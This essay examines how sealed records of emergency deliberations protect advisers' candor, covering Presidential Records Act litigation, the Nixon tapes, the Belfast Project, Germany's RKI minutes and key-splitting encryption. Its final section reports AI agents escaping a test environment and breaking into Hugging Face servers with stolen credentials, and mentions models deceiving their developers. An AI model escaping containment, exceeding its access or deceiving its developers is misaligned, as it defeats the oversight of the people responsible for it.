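The Court also denied that advisers need permanent secrecy, saying that neither practical necessity nor the Constitution required an "absolute barrier to all outside disclosure". Confidentiality had always been limited and "subject to erosion over time", and that had been enough for advisers to speak candidly. The Court weighed the limited intrusion against the public's interest in understanding its own history and the needs of later presidents, who should not have to depend on a predecessor's whim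 to find out what he had decided.

The point about archivists is persuasive, because an adviser has little to fear from a professional who reads thousands of pages and may not repeat them. The appeal to history is weaker. Earlier advisers knew that their papers might open one day, but they also knew that the president they served would set the terms, and they may have trusted him more than they would have trusted a law. The Court also had no measure of how candid they had been, so it could not know whether the limits on secrecy had made them less candid.

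When the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender tapes for a criminal trial in 1974, it reasoned that such demands were too rare to make advisers guarded. That is sensible for criminal trials, but it can't justify the Presidential Records Act of 1978, under which records are normally released. The Act has to rely on the delay before release to keep advisers candid.

Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in 1977, predicted that the ruling would hang over every later president and his advisers like a sword of Damocles, but he had no measurements to support his view either. Discussion at the Federal Reserve later became stiffer but did not stop, which suggests that the effect on candor lies somewhere between what he and the majority expected.

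### The Justice Department's case against the Act

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows. In an opinion of 1 April 2026, it argued mainly that Congress has no power to regulate a president's papers without a specific legislative need for them. It added a supporting argument about candor, that the mere possibility of publication threatens to discourage advisers from giving unpopular advice.

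The opinion explains why privilege might not reassure them. Claiming privilege hurts a president politically, so he may decide not to. If a former president claims it, his successor or a court may reject the claim. Presidents must make the claim personally, so only the current president can protect the papers of one who has died. The opinion adds that archivists have so much to review that they may release something by mistake, and that complying with the Act takes time White House staff could spend advising the president.

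The argument about uncertainty is good, and Lord O'Donnell made a similar complaint in Britain. The point about death is also realistic. Presidents are often older than their advisers, so an adviser of 35 may well outlive the president, the only person with a strong reason to protect the adviser's memo.

But most of the reasoning comes from the office's earlier opinions about making advisers testify to Congress. The office concedes that this is not a "perfect analogue", and the difference in timing matters a great deal. A hostile committee can question an adviser next month about advice that is still controversial, whereas the Act would usually open the same advice years after the president had left office. The passages on candor contain little about how much this delay would reassure advisers, and no example of an adviser who held back because of the Act.

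The proposed alternative would not protect advisers much either. Presidents who own their papers can seal them, but they can also sell them, publish them or leave them to their children. The opinion quotes an earlier court's description of these freedoms. It also accepts that the old system lost documents of public interest. An adviser would gain only if he trusted the president more than he trusted the Archivist, and the public could lose the record altogether.

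In 1978 the same office had told Congress that the bill raised "no substantial separation of powers problems". In its new opinion, the office says this advice has "not withstood the test of time". Its legal position has changed faster than any evidence about how advisers behave.

### Judge Bates's reply

The day after the opinion, the White House gave its staff new guidance. They still had to preserve work material and use official email, but they had to keep text messages only if these were the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained information not available elsewhere.

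The American Historical Association and American Oversight sued on 6 April, and two press and ethics groups followed. On 20 May Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Act was probably constitutional. He thought staff might not recognize which messages were worth keeping, and that nobody could recover the ones they deleted. This problem is worse in an emergency, when a message that later proves important may seem trivial.

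Bates based his view on candor on the 1977 case and the delay before release. He wrote that by the time unpopular advice comes out, the issue will have lost its importance, and that a former president can still go to court to protect the advice. He found it "difficult to imagine" that advisers would hold back under these conditions. He also noted that presidents, including Donald Trump in his first term, had complied for nearly 50 years, and that papers from the current term would not open for at least eight years.

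The delay is a strong reply to an argument that mostly ignores it, but Bates claims too much. An issue can fade while the adviser's career continues. When Reagan's papers reached their 12-year limit, Colin Powell, his former national security adviser, had just become secretary of state. Presidents' compliance shows that they could tolerate the Act, but it is weak evidence about their advisers, who could write less and would have had no reason to complain.

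George W. Bush gave a well-known sign of such caution shortly before he took office in 2001, when he told friends and relatives that he would stop using email. His lawyers had warned him that people could request his emails, and he did not want those out to embarrass him to read his private conversations. He could still have these conversations by telephone, and they were with friends more than advisers, but the example makes it easy to imagine the effect of possible disclosure.

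Bates also suggested that the absence of another Watergate shows that the Act is working. This is weak evidence, because much else changed after 1974, including what presidents were willing to record. His ruling does not depend on this argument, because the government wanted to set aside a law that Congress had passed and produced very little evidence that the law was doing harm.

The order took effect on 26 May. It covers the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, her deputy Stephen Miller, the National Security Council and other staff in the Executive Office of the President, according to CBS News. It does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance. Bates said that the Act binds the president, but courts are very reluctant to give a president direct orders. Staff must preserve anything Trump sends them, but he would break no court order if he wrote a note during a crisis, showed it to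 nobody and threw it away.

The government appealed on 2 June. On 30 June Bates paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends but left his order in force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. In August, lawmakers and national security veterans joined the former archivists in supporting the order, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026).

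The appeals court heard the case on 16 October. The administration claims that the papers belong to Trump and not to the American people, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that the judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his own work documents would end. No decision had been reported by early December, and the case may go to the Supreme Court.

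In the meantime, people advising Trump cannot know what will happen to their memos. Under the Act, the public could request most of them from January 2034 and restricted ones from January 2041. If the government wins, Trump could destroy or publish them. This period is therefore a poor test of how delayed release affects candor, because the delay works only if people trust the release date.

### Delays in other places

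Britain's Public Records Act of 1958 kept most government files closed for 50 years. Parliament cut this to 30 years in 1967 and to 20 in 2010, and the archives moved to the 20-year rule by releasing two years' files at a time. In 2009, a review led by the newspaper editor Paul Dacre had recommended 15 years, arguing that the 30-year rule was out of date now that people could request recent papers. The government chose 20 to balance openness against protecting officials' advice and the cost of reviewing files faster.

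People can request a British government file under the Freedom of Information Act however recent it is, as they did with the Cabinet minutes about Iraq, so the British rule does not guarantee 20 years of secrecy. The exemption for policy advice lapses after 20 years. A British official therefore knows when that exemption will end but not how soon someone might read the advice, which matters more for candor. An American president who restricts a memo for 12 years gives its author something closer to a minimum period of secrecy.

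The Bank of England's eight-year delay for interest-rate transcripts is also meant as a minimum. Warsh thought a delay of about that length would protect the discussion and still let outsiders judge it. The committee's outside members can serve for at most six years, so they will all have left before their transcripts are published, though many will still be working elsewhere. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay, by contrast, was based on a guess about what the Justice Department would defend.

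South Korea seals presidential papers for longer than the United States does. Under a 2007 law, a departing president can close sensitive records for up to 15 years, or up to 30 if they concern someone's private life. Earlier presidents had often taken or destroyed their papers, and legislators meant the long seal to persuade later presidents to leave a proper record. Bates gave a different justification, that the delay was long enough for advisers to be honest.

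A long seal under the Korean law can also hide a failure. After President Park Geun-hye was removed in 2017, the acting president, Hwang Kyo-ahn, had the power to seal her office's records. The records he sealed included papers about the 2014 sinking of the Sewol ferry, which killed 304 people, many of them schoolchildren. Hwang had been a minister in Park's government at the time. Somebody with no stake in the contents should decide which records to seal, or at least check the decision.

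### What should set the length of a delay

None of these numbers comes from a calculation. Neither the Justice Department nor Bates explained why 12 years is better than eight or 20. A group choosing its own delay should first consider how much longer the people in the room, especially the youngest, will be working. Closing the whole record for 35 years to protect a 30-year-old analyst's career would be excessive, so the archive could open the discussion after 10 or 15 years and keep junior people's names closed for longer.

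The Presidential Records Act starts the closure period at the end of a presidency, so people who speak late in the term have less time before their words can be released. Counting from the end of each emergency would be fairer for a body that handles emergencies. The last day of a pandemic is hard to define, so the rule should specify who declares it.

Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most US federal crimes. In England, people generally have six years to sue for negligence, or three for a personal injury. A participant will feel safer if the record opens after these limits have passed, but a victim who first learns of a mistake from that record would then be too late to sue. To keep the delay from blocking such claims, the law could let a judge read the record as soon as somebody brings a plausible one. It could instead pause the time limits while the record is sealed, though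 this would prolong the fear that the seal was supposed to relieve. The first solution seems better, because it exposes participants to well-founded claims without leaving everyone at risk for decades.

Some information stays dangerous regardless of its age. A description of a weakness in a power grid is dangerous until someone fixes the weakness, and a method for making a weapon may never become safe to publish. If the whole record has a single release date, and that date is late enough for the most dangerous page, hundreds of harmless pages stay closed too. The custodian should be able to hold back particular passages after the main release, with a written reason and a date to review them.

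The last consideration favors a short delay. The next emergency may come before the record of the previous one opens. If emergencies of a certain kind happen at random and n years apart on average, the chance of at least one during a delay of T years is

1 − e^(−T/n)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a country faces a serious banking crisis every ten years on average. The chance of another within a five-year delay is about 39%. It rises to 70% for 12 years and 86% for 20. The people handling that crisis would have to manage without the best account of what went wrong last time, unless somebody had let them read it early.

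A delay long enough to protect a young adviser will therefore usually be much too long for the next emergency team, which needs the records sooner. The solution is to open the records to different readers on different dates.

### Letting some people read before the public

Under tiered release, different readers get access at different times. The Presidential Records Act already works this way. While records are restricted, the Archivist can show them to the current president for official business, to a congressional committee, to the former president and to anyone with a valid subpoena, subject to claims of privilege. An emergency body could use a similar arrangement:

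| Reader | When | Purpose | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next shift and later teams | At once | Carrying on the work | Official use only |
| Independent inspector | Within a few months | Finding mistakes | Publishes findings without naming or quoting speakers |
| Judge | When a case requires it | Deciding who is liable | Reads privately and releases only what is relevant |
| Public | After a fixed delay | Accountability and history | Custodian holds back passages that are still dangerous |

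The tier for judges has a precedent in the tapes that Nixon surrendered in 1974. They went first to the trial judge, who listened in private and gave prosecutors only the relevant parts. The prosecutors got the evidence they needed, while most of what Nixon's advisers had said on the tapes stayed closed for the time being.

Air accident investigation is probably the closest model for an inspector. Airliners record their pilots' conversation, and investigators listen to it within days of a crash. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to publish the sound, but the board releases a transcript of the relevant parts. Airlines can then learn from the accident without the pilots' last words being broadcast on television. The comparison is limited because pilots have to talk to each other to fly the aircraft, while an adviser can choose to say nothing.

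The inspector's powers will affect how people speak. If the inspector can dismiss participants, or report them to a minister who can, sealing the archive from the public will do little to reassure them. Judging by the accountability experiments, discussion might even improve if participants can't guess the inspector's views. No one seems to have tested this with a real emergency committee.

Legislators have a strong claim to see the record while it is sealed, because they may need to change the law before the public release. But the Office of Legal Counsel points out that congressional investigators are often adversaries of the administration and may take candid advice out of context. Congressional staff quickly leaked the Three Mile Island transcripts, which supports this concern. A legislature could instead receive the inspector's report and send one or two members to check it against the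 record, without taking copies.

The 9/11 commission accepted such restrictions. In 2003 the White House let a few of the commission's representatives read President Bush's daily intelligence briefs, and it reviewed the notes they took away. The commission got much of what it needed, although its other members had to trust their colleagues' summaries. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a reader who finds something shocking is likely to want it made public.

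## How sealed records are opened early, and what encryption can prevent

A delay protects candor only if the people in the room believe in it. The earlier inequality took the release date as certain. Suppose instead that an adviser sees a chance s that the record will open at once, and otherwise expects it to open on schedule after T years. The expected cost of speaking is then

C × [s + (1 − s) × βᵀ]

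With the same invented numbers as before (a benefit B of 0.10, a cost C of 0.20 and β of 0.9), the discounted cost under a twelve-year seal that the adviser trusts completely is 0.056. It rises to 0.10, equal to the benefit, when s is about 0.30, and the adviser says nothing if s is higher.

| Chance of immediate opening | Shortest delay at which the adviser speaks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 7.7 years |
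| 20% | 9.3 years |
| 30% | 11.9 years |
| 40% | 17.0 years |
| 50% or more | No delay is long enough |

A longer seal can make up for only a little distrust. A body whose secrets have often come out would gain more from honoring its existing seals than from extending them by ten years.

The formula overstates how well a seal protects speakers because it treats early opening as random. In practice, people fight hardest to open the records of meetings that went badly, so a remark is most likely to come out early when it will do its speaker the most harm.

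### The Nixon tapes

A court can order a record opened even if its custodian promised to keep it sealed. In *United States v. Nixon*, decided in July 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to surrender tapes for the trial of seven men who had worked for the White House or his re-election campaign. His lawyers claimed an absolute privilege. The Court agreed that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", and recognized a presumptive privilege for a president's conversations. But it held that a general interest in confidentiality had to give way to a criminal court's need for specific evidence.

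The justices thought such demands were too rare to make advisers guarded, and they supported this view with an argument Justice Benjamin Cardozo had made about juries in 1933. Cardozo wrote that an honest juror of reasonable firmness will speak his mind as long as the rules keep the merely curious and the malicious from learning what was said in deliberations. He thought the chance of an occasional "timid soul" holding back was too small to worry about.

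In other words, the Court assumed that s was small. For most presidential conversations it surely is, and a 5% chance of opening would raise the adviser's expected loss only from 0.056 to 0.064. But in an emergency meeting, when people have died and somebody may have broken the law, an adviser could reasonably put the chance much higher.

The ruling is also narrow. It did not cover civil lawsuits, demands from Congress or state secrets, and the Court noted that judges traditionally defer to presidents on military and diplomatic matters. The record of a missile crisis would therefore be harder to open than the record of a pandemic.

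When the justices weighed the effect on candor, they did not discuss that a president might stop recording, as presidents since Nixon seem to have done.

### Interviews sealed until death

In 2001 researchers began recording people who had taken part in the conflict in Northern Ireland, including former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Their Belfast Project stored the interviews at Boston College in Massachusetts and promised to keep each one secret until the interviewee died. According to Courthouse News, the promise held only "to the extent American law allows". Former paramilitaries deciding whether to talk could easily have paid less attention to that condition than to the promise of secrecy.

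The exception mattered within ten years. British police were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, a Belfast mother of ten whom the Provisional IRA killed in 1972 as a suspected informer. In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed the interviews on Britain's behalf under a treaty between the two countries, according to RCFP, an American press-freedom group. The college handed over the interviews of a participant who had died and fought to withhold the rest. The courts would not give academic researchers a privilege to protect their sources. But although a trial judge had ordered the release of 85 interviews, according to Justia's *United States v. Trs. of Boston College* (2013), the appeals court cut the number to 11 because the others had too little to do with the McConville case.

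The tapes were poor evidence. Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, with soliciting the murder, relying on an interview they said was his. In 2019 a Belfast judge ruled it too unreliable to use, and the jury cleared him. Part of the difficulty was that people who expected secrecy had been as free to lie or settle scores as to tell the truth. Sealing a record removes a reason to be accurate along with a reason to be guarded, which is the discipline effect again.

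The Belfast Project's directors had warned that the subpoenas would frighten people away from similar projects. Their lawyer told the appeals court that promises of confidentiality were "what made possible" the project, according to another RCFP report. He was probably right, but the claim that the subpoenas would deter later interviews was an advocate's prediction. Testing it would require counting how many people refused such interviews before and after 2011. In 2014 the college offered to return recordings to interviewees who wanted them, which protects the speakers but may deprive historians of the record.

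### The Robert Koch Institute's minutes

The minutes of the Covid crisis team at the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's federal public health agency, came out in stages, through a lawsuit, an official release and a leak. In May 2021 Paul Schreyer, a journalist at the online magazine Multipolar, asked for the minutes up to the end of April 2021. He sued in November 2021 because he had received no answer, according to the judgment of the Verwaltungsgericht Berlin (2024), the administrative court that heard the case. He received the minutes, heavily redacted, in April 2023.

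Multipolar published the minutes of the Robert Koch Institute's COVID-19 crisis team in March 2024 with more than a thousand passages blacked out. The most damaging redaction hid a single name in a passage from 16 March 2020. The Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung der Protokolle des Robert-Koch-Instituts zum Corona-Krisenstab* (2024), the German government's written answer to a parliamentary question, reproduces the passage. According to the passage, a new risk assessment had been ready since the weekend, the rating would go up that week, and the institute would publish the assessment as soon as the person whose name was blacked out gave a signal. The next day the rating rose from "moderate" to "high".

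Readers speculated that the person whose name was withheld was a politician. The health minister, Karl Lauterbach, denied it, and opposition politicians called for a parliamentary inquiry, according to the news report *RKI-Protokolle veröffentlicht*. At the end of May the institute published most of the missing text. The name was Lars Schaade, the institute's own vice-president, as Schreyer himself reported. The government had said it withheld the name to protect an employee's personal data, but the blank made the passage look far more sinister than it was.

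Publishing the name didn't end the argument. A junior health minister explained that the institute's president and vice-president had made the decision on a Sunday without other staff. Some journalists thought the unredacted minutes disproved the theory that politicians had ordered it, while Multipolar remained doubtful. In May 2026 Schaade, by then the institute's president, gave a parliamentary commission the figures behind the decision. His *ergänzende schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Schaade, 2026) showed that reported cases had risen from 1,139 to 6,012 in the week to 16 March 2020 and were doubling about every three days. The figures strongly support raising the rating, but a sentence of reasons in the original minutes would have been much harder to dismiss than an explanation given six years later.

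The minutes for 29 June 2020 support the critics better. They record that the risk was still high and that the health ministry had instructed the institute not to change the rating before 1 July. This is hard to reconcile with Lauterbach's statement in March 2024 that the institute had worked independently of political instructions. The government could not say how often the ministry and the institute had consulted about the rating, because nobody had kept count.

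On 23 July 2024 the journalist Aya Velázquez published the whole set for 2020 to 2023 without redactions. Heise's *#RKIFiles* attributes the leak to a whistleblower. The institute condemned the release of personal data and business secrets, and initially said it had not checked the files, according to *RKI kritisiert Veröffentlichung ungeschwärzter Corona-Protokolle*. In court that November, it confirmed that the leaked copies of the minutes Schreyer had sued for were complete and unaltered.

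The same court ruled that junior staff named in three early emails should stay anonymous unless they agreed otherwise. This protection came too late for the minutes, which anyone could already download with the names included. The judge did not decide whether publicity would stigmatize the people concerned. The Bundesregierung's *Konsequenzen aus der Veröffentlichung des kompletten Datensatzes aller Sitzungsprotokolle des Robert Koch-Instituts* (2025), another written answer, reprints a question that mentions one consequence. A lawyer had reportedly filed a criminal complaint against the deputy head of the institute's legal department, over an allegation that the institute had altered minutes before releasing them. Anybody can file such a complaint, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing by the official. There is no good evidence of what happened to most of the other people named.

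The government warned in its 2025 answer that individual remarks in the minutes did not necessarily reflect the institute's agreed position. That warning is fair for any record of a discussion, but people have still misused the minutes. *RKI-Protokolle belegen keine erfundene Pandemie* (Wannenmacher, 2026) checks a notice that cited them as proof that the whole pandemic was a deception.

According to the minutes from June 2020, staff could cite data protection if they did not want to hand over data, and could black out parts of minutes, so the team was thinking about outside readers early on. Yet on 5 November 2021, six months after Schreyer's request, the note-taker recorded that the phrase "pandemic of the unvaccinated" was scientifically incorrect and that the minister at the time, Jens Spahn, presumably used it on purpose. Officials would hardly have been this candid in writing if they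 had expected the public to read it within three years.

The institute had classified the minutes, and its staff may have spoken frankly because they trusted that protection. After the leak, the next crisis team has reason to doubt it. An agency could respond by publishing its records on its own initiative before they leak, which would at least let it decide whose names to remove. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Paul-Ehrlich-Institut veröffentlicht Krisenstabsunterlagen aus COVID-19-Pandemie* (2026) reported that the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator, put about 240 pages of its own Covid crisis papers online in November 2026.

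The RKI did keep one document closed, a crisis plan of 22 pages plus annexes that sets out who does what in an epidemic. The court accepted that the plan was still essentially in use and that somebody could exploit it to disrupt the response. That argument did not depend on whether the people who wrote it objected to publication.

### Records that never open

A custodian who fears that a record will be opened early may destroy it. In 2005 CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of the interrogation of two terrorism suspects. The officer who gave the order said he wanted to protect colleagues who appeared on them. Prosecutors investigated and charged nobody.

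Other records survive without anyone outside the government knowing that they exist. Britain declared an emergency in Kenya in 1952 and detained tens of thousands of people during the Mau Mau uprising. As it withdrew from its colonies, officials burned many sensitive files and shipped others home. The Foreign Office kept about 8,800 of them at Hanslope Park, a secure site in Buckinghamshire, long after the law should have led to their release. It acknowledged them in 2011, when elderly Kenyans were suing over torture, and two years later the government agreed to pay more than 5,000 claimants about £20 million. A thirty-year rule had not helped the claimants get the files, because nobody outside the government could request records that were not listed in any public catalogue.

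A custodian can also lose the information needed to understand a record it has kept. The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, relayed a report that the college could not find the coded key identifying three of the seven interviewees whose tapes were still in dispute. Encryption makes this worse because losing a key can make the entire archive unreadable.

### Splitting a key

Encryption scrambles a record so that only someone with the key can read it. Whoever holds the key can open the archive early or lose the key, so a single keyholder is a poor choice for a long seal. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among, say, five custodians so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it.

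Suppose the key is 6, though a real one might have nearly 80 digits. The archivist picks two more numbers at random, here 5 and 1. For custodian number x, the archivist calculates 6 + 5x + 1x², divides by 17 and uses the remainder as that custodian's share.

| Custodian | 6 + 5x + 1x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 13 |
| 4 | 42 | 8 |
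| 5 | 56 | 5 |

The archivist then destroys the key and the two random numbers. Years later, custodians 1, 2 and 3 agree to open the archive. They take three times the first share, subtract three times the second and add the third, which gives 36 − 9 + 13 = 40. Dividing 40 by 17 leaves a remainder of 6, which is the key. Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers, because three points determine a curve of this type.

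Two points are not enough to recover the key. Custodians 1 and 2 know only their shares, 12 and 3, and every key from 0 to 16 is consistent with both. For example, a key of 0 would have produced the same shares if the archivist's random numbers had been 14 and 15. More computing power doesn't help, because the two shares don't contain the missing information.

The scheme assumes that the archivist destroyed the key and that no three custodians will collude. It protects well against one disloyal or careless person. If each share has a 10% chance of being stolen over the life of the seal, and the thefts are independent, a thief has less than a 1% chance of getting three. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because five custodians who answer to one government can all receive the same order at once. Putting them in different countries makes that harder, though the British police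 obtained the Belfast tapes from across the Atlantic.

Losing shares over time is a bigger problem than theft, because custodians die, institutions close and people throw out old safes. If fewer than three shares are left, nobody can ever read the record. If each share has a 2% chance of disappearing in any year, the chance of this happening is 7% after 12 years and 42% after 30. Custodians can avoid this by meeting every few years to issue new shares of the same key, replace anyone who has gone and destroy the old shares. An old share that a thief has copied won't work with the new ones.

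A split key protects only the sealed copy. If the source of the RKI leak had ordinary access to the working files, as many of an agency's staff usually do, even the strongest encryption in the archive would not have prevented the leak.

### Time-lock encryption

In 1996 Shamir, Ronald Rivest and David Wagner described time-lock encryption, which seals a record without custodians. Recovering the key requires a long calculation whose steps must be done one after another, so using more computers doesn't speed it up.

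In a toy version, the solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by 253 and keeps the remainder, then repeats the process with that remainder. Ten rounds give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The archivist adds the last number, 71, to the key, 6, and publishes the total, 77. Anyone who wants the key must work through the ten rounds and subtract the result from 77.

The archivist has a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power of 1,024. Someone who knows that 253 is 11 × 23 can divide 1,024 by 10 × 22 and raise 2 to the power of the remainder, 144, to get the same answer. This saves little effort here, but in a puzzle with trillions of squarings, the archivist can find in a moment an answer that would take anyone else years. Other people could use the shortcut only if they could find the two factors of a number with hundreds of digits.

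In 1999, Rivest set a public puzzle of this kind that required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. A team using specialized hardware was on course to solve it in about two months. An adviser who had relied on that puzzle in mid-career to keep a record sealed would have been exposed 15 years early.

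The delay also begins only when somebody starts the calculation. If nobody is willing to run a computer for years to read the minutes of a forgotten flood, the record stays sealed. A time lock therefore sets the amount of computation needed to open a record, which makes it a poor way to set an opening date.

A newer design ties decryption to a date. A network of organizations jointly publishes a new number every few seconds, and an archivist can encrypt a record so that only the number due at a chosen moment will unlock it. One such network, drand, has offered this since the early 2020s. The design still depends on custodians, who are now the network's members. Enough of them acting together could produce a future number early, and if the network shuts down before the chosen date, the record is lost.

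### Code-breaking over decades

Encryption on a record sealed for thirty years has to withstand thirty years of progress in codebreaking. Someone can copy the encrypted file today and keep it until they are able to break the encryption. If the archive later switches to stronger encryption, the change does not protect copies that were already stolen.

The best-known threat is a large quantum computer, which could quickly factor the numbers behind Rivest's puzzle and so let anyone use the archivist's shortcut. It would also break drand's current design and much of the encryption people use to exchange keys. A file encrypted with a long secret key is much less vulnerable. Cryptographers have developed replacements for the methods a quantum computer would break, but these rely on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so a discovery could weaken them too.

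Shamir's method does not have this weakness, because two shares reveal nothing about the key, however clever the attacker is. An archivist could also split the record itself, giving each custodian a piece as long as the whole, so that there would be no cipher to break. The five pieces would need as much storage as five copies of the record, which is trivial for minutes or a decision log but less so for months of video. For a written record that must stay closed for decades, this looks like the best technical choice, provided the archivist hands over the pieces in person and does not send them in encrypted messages, which an eavesdropper could store and try to decrypt later.

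### Opening a seal for cause

A seal that no court could open would protect conspirators as well as frank advisers. If President Yoon's cabinet meeting on martial law had been recorded under a thirty-year time lock, South Korea's courts would have had to try the participants without the recording. Such a lock blocks every request until it expires, even one from a murder inquiry. This is a decisive objection to using time locks for bodies with real power.

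Custodians who hold a split key can still allow exceptions. They can promise in writing to open the record early for defined causes, such as when a judge finds good reason to suspect that someone committed a serious crime at the meeting. The judge could then read the record privately and release only the relevant parts, as in the Nixon case.

Every exception adds to s, but the earlier figures suggest that advisers can still be candid if the exception is small. An adviser who sees a 10% chance of immediate opening needs a delay of 7.7 years instead of 6.6 to speak candidly. A narrow exception for serious crime also puts most of the risk on people who are planning such crimes, and the group loses nothing if those people keep quiet. But it also exposes an honest adviser whose suggestion about rationing ventilators might look criminal to a prosecutor two years later, and who has to rely on the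 judge.

Custodians can't promise to defy the law. If a legislature adds new causes for opening records after people have spoken, or a court orders custodians to produce their shares of the key, they will have to comply or risk jail. A seal that holds only if they accept jail is unreliable. Custodians should explain the exceptions before anyone speaks, in plainer words than the Belfast interviewees got. They should also publish a yearly count of requests received and records opened, so that the next adviser can estimate s from data instead of rumor.

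## Record rules for bodies taking AI emergency decisions

When a dangerous AI system requires an urgent decision, a company's board or safety committee may have to halt a training run or withdraw a model that customers already use. A government crisis group may have to decide whether to order the company to do so. An incident that could call for such decisions has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of the environment where it was testing them. Using stolen credentials, the agents had then broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

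The public can request a government group's papers under freedom of information law, and an archive will eventually receive them. Private companies aren't subject to these requests, so members of a company's committee mostly have to worry about courts, regulators and their own management reading their records.

### What the law already requires

Three American states have passed laws on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53 requires these companies to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves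 out third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The 72 hours start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

The reports can be short. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists four items for New York: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives a similar list for California. Neither list includes the options the company considered or the objections its staff raised, so a company could file everything on either list even if nobody took notes when it met to discuss the incident.

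Companies may not have to report some emergencies. California's categories of reportable incident include a loss of control that causes death or injury and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company that withdraws a suspect model before it hurts anyone may not have to report under either category, although its record of the near miss could be very useful to others.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. Law firms disagree about how much of the report others will see. Skadden says the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state,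 while Crowell & Moring says the developer publishes a summary and gives the state a copy of the report on request. Either way, an auditor examining how a company handles risk would have good reason to ask for any decision logs it kept.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to produce a safety framework, report serious incidents and describe how they decided to go ahead with a model. The last requirement comes closer to a record of deliberation, but it suits a planned release better than an emergency decision.

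California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and officials must restrict reports about internal use to people who need to see them. This should make companies more willing to report. But the law does little for an adviser inside a company, whose words are in company files that a manager can read and a court can demand.

### Two disputes at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board abruptly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days. Outsiders later learned much of what they know about the decision from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

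Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, from October 2025, he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that included screenshots. He said he used a form of disappearing email because he feared the memo would leak. The memo survived, and the lawyers questioning him had it as Exhibit 19.

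Sutskever was willing to write a great deal for a few readers he trusted, but the disappearing email suggests that he did not trust ordinary channels to keep it from everyone else. In a dispute about the chief executive, the chief executive may well be the reader who worries a writer most. A board therefore needs a log-keeper and a storage system that management does not control.

Mira Murati testified that while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She said this was incorrect and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one witness's account, and a log entry written by a lawyer would have been much better evidence of the lawyers' advice. A safety committee could adopt a rule that legal clearance counts only once the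 lawyer who gave it has entered it in the log.

The litigation also exposed the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the documents stayed public. Executives who avoid official minutes but keep personal notes may still have to explain those notes in court.

The second dispute followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's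 technical contact.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni said OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

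The three published the four-page letter on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to three bodies at the company, including its Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that the way the company had handled and explained the firings was "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI and had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

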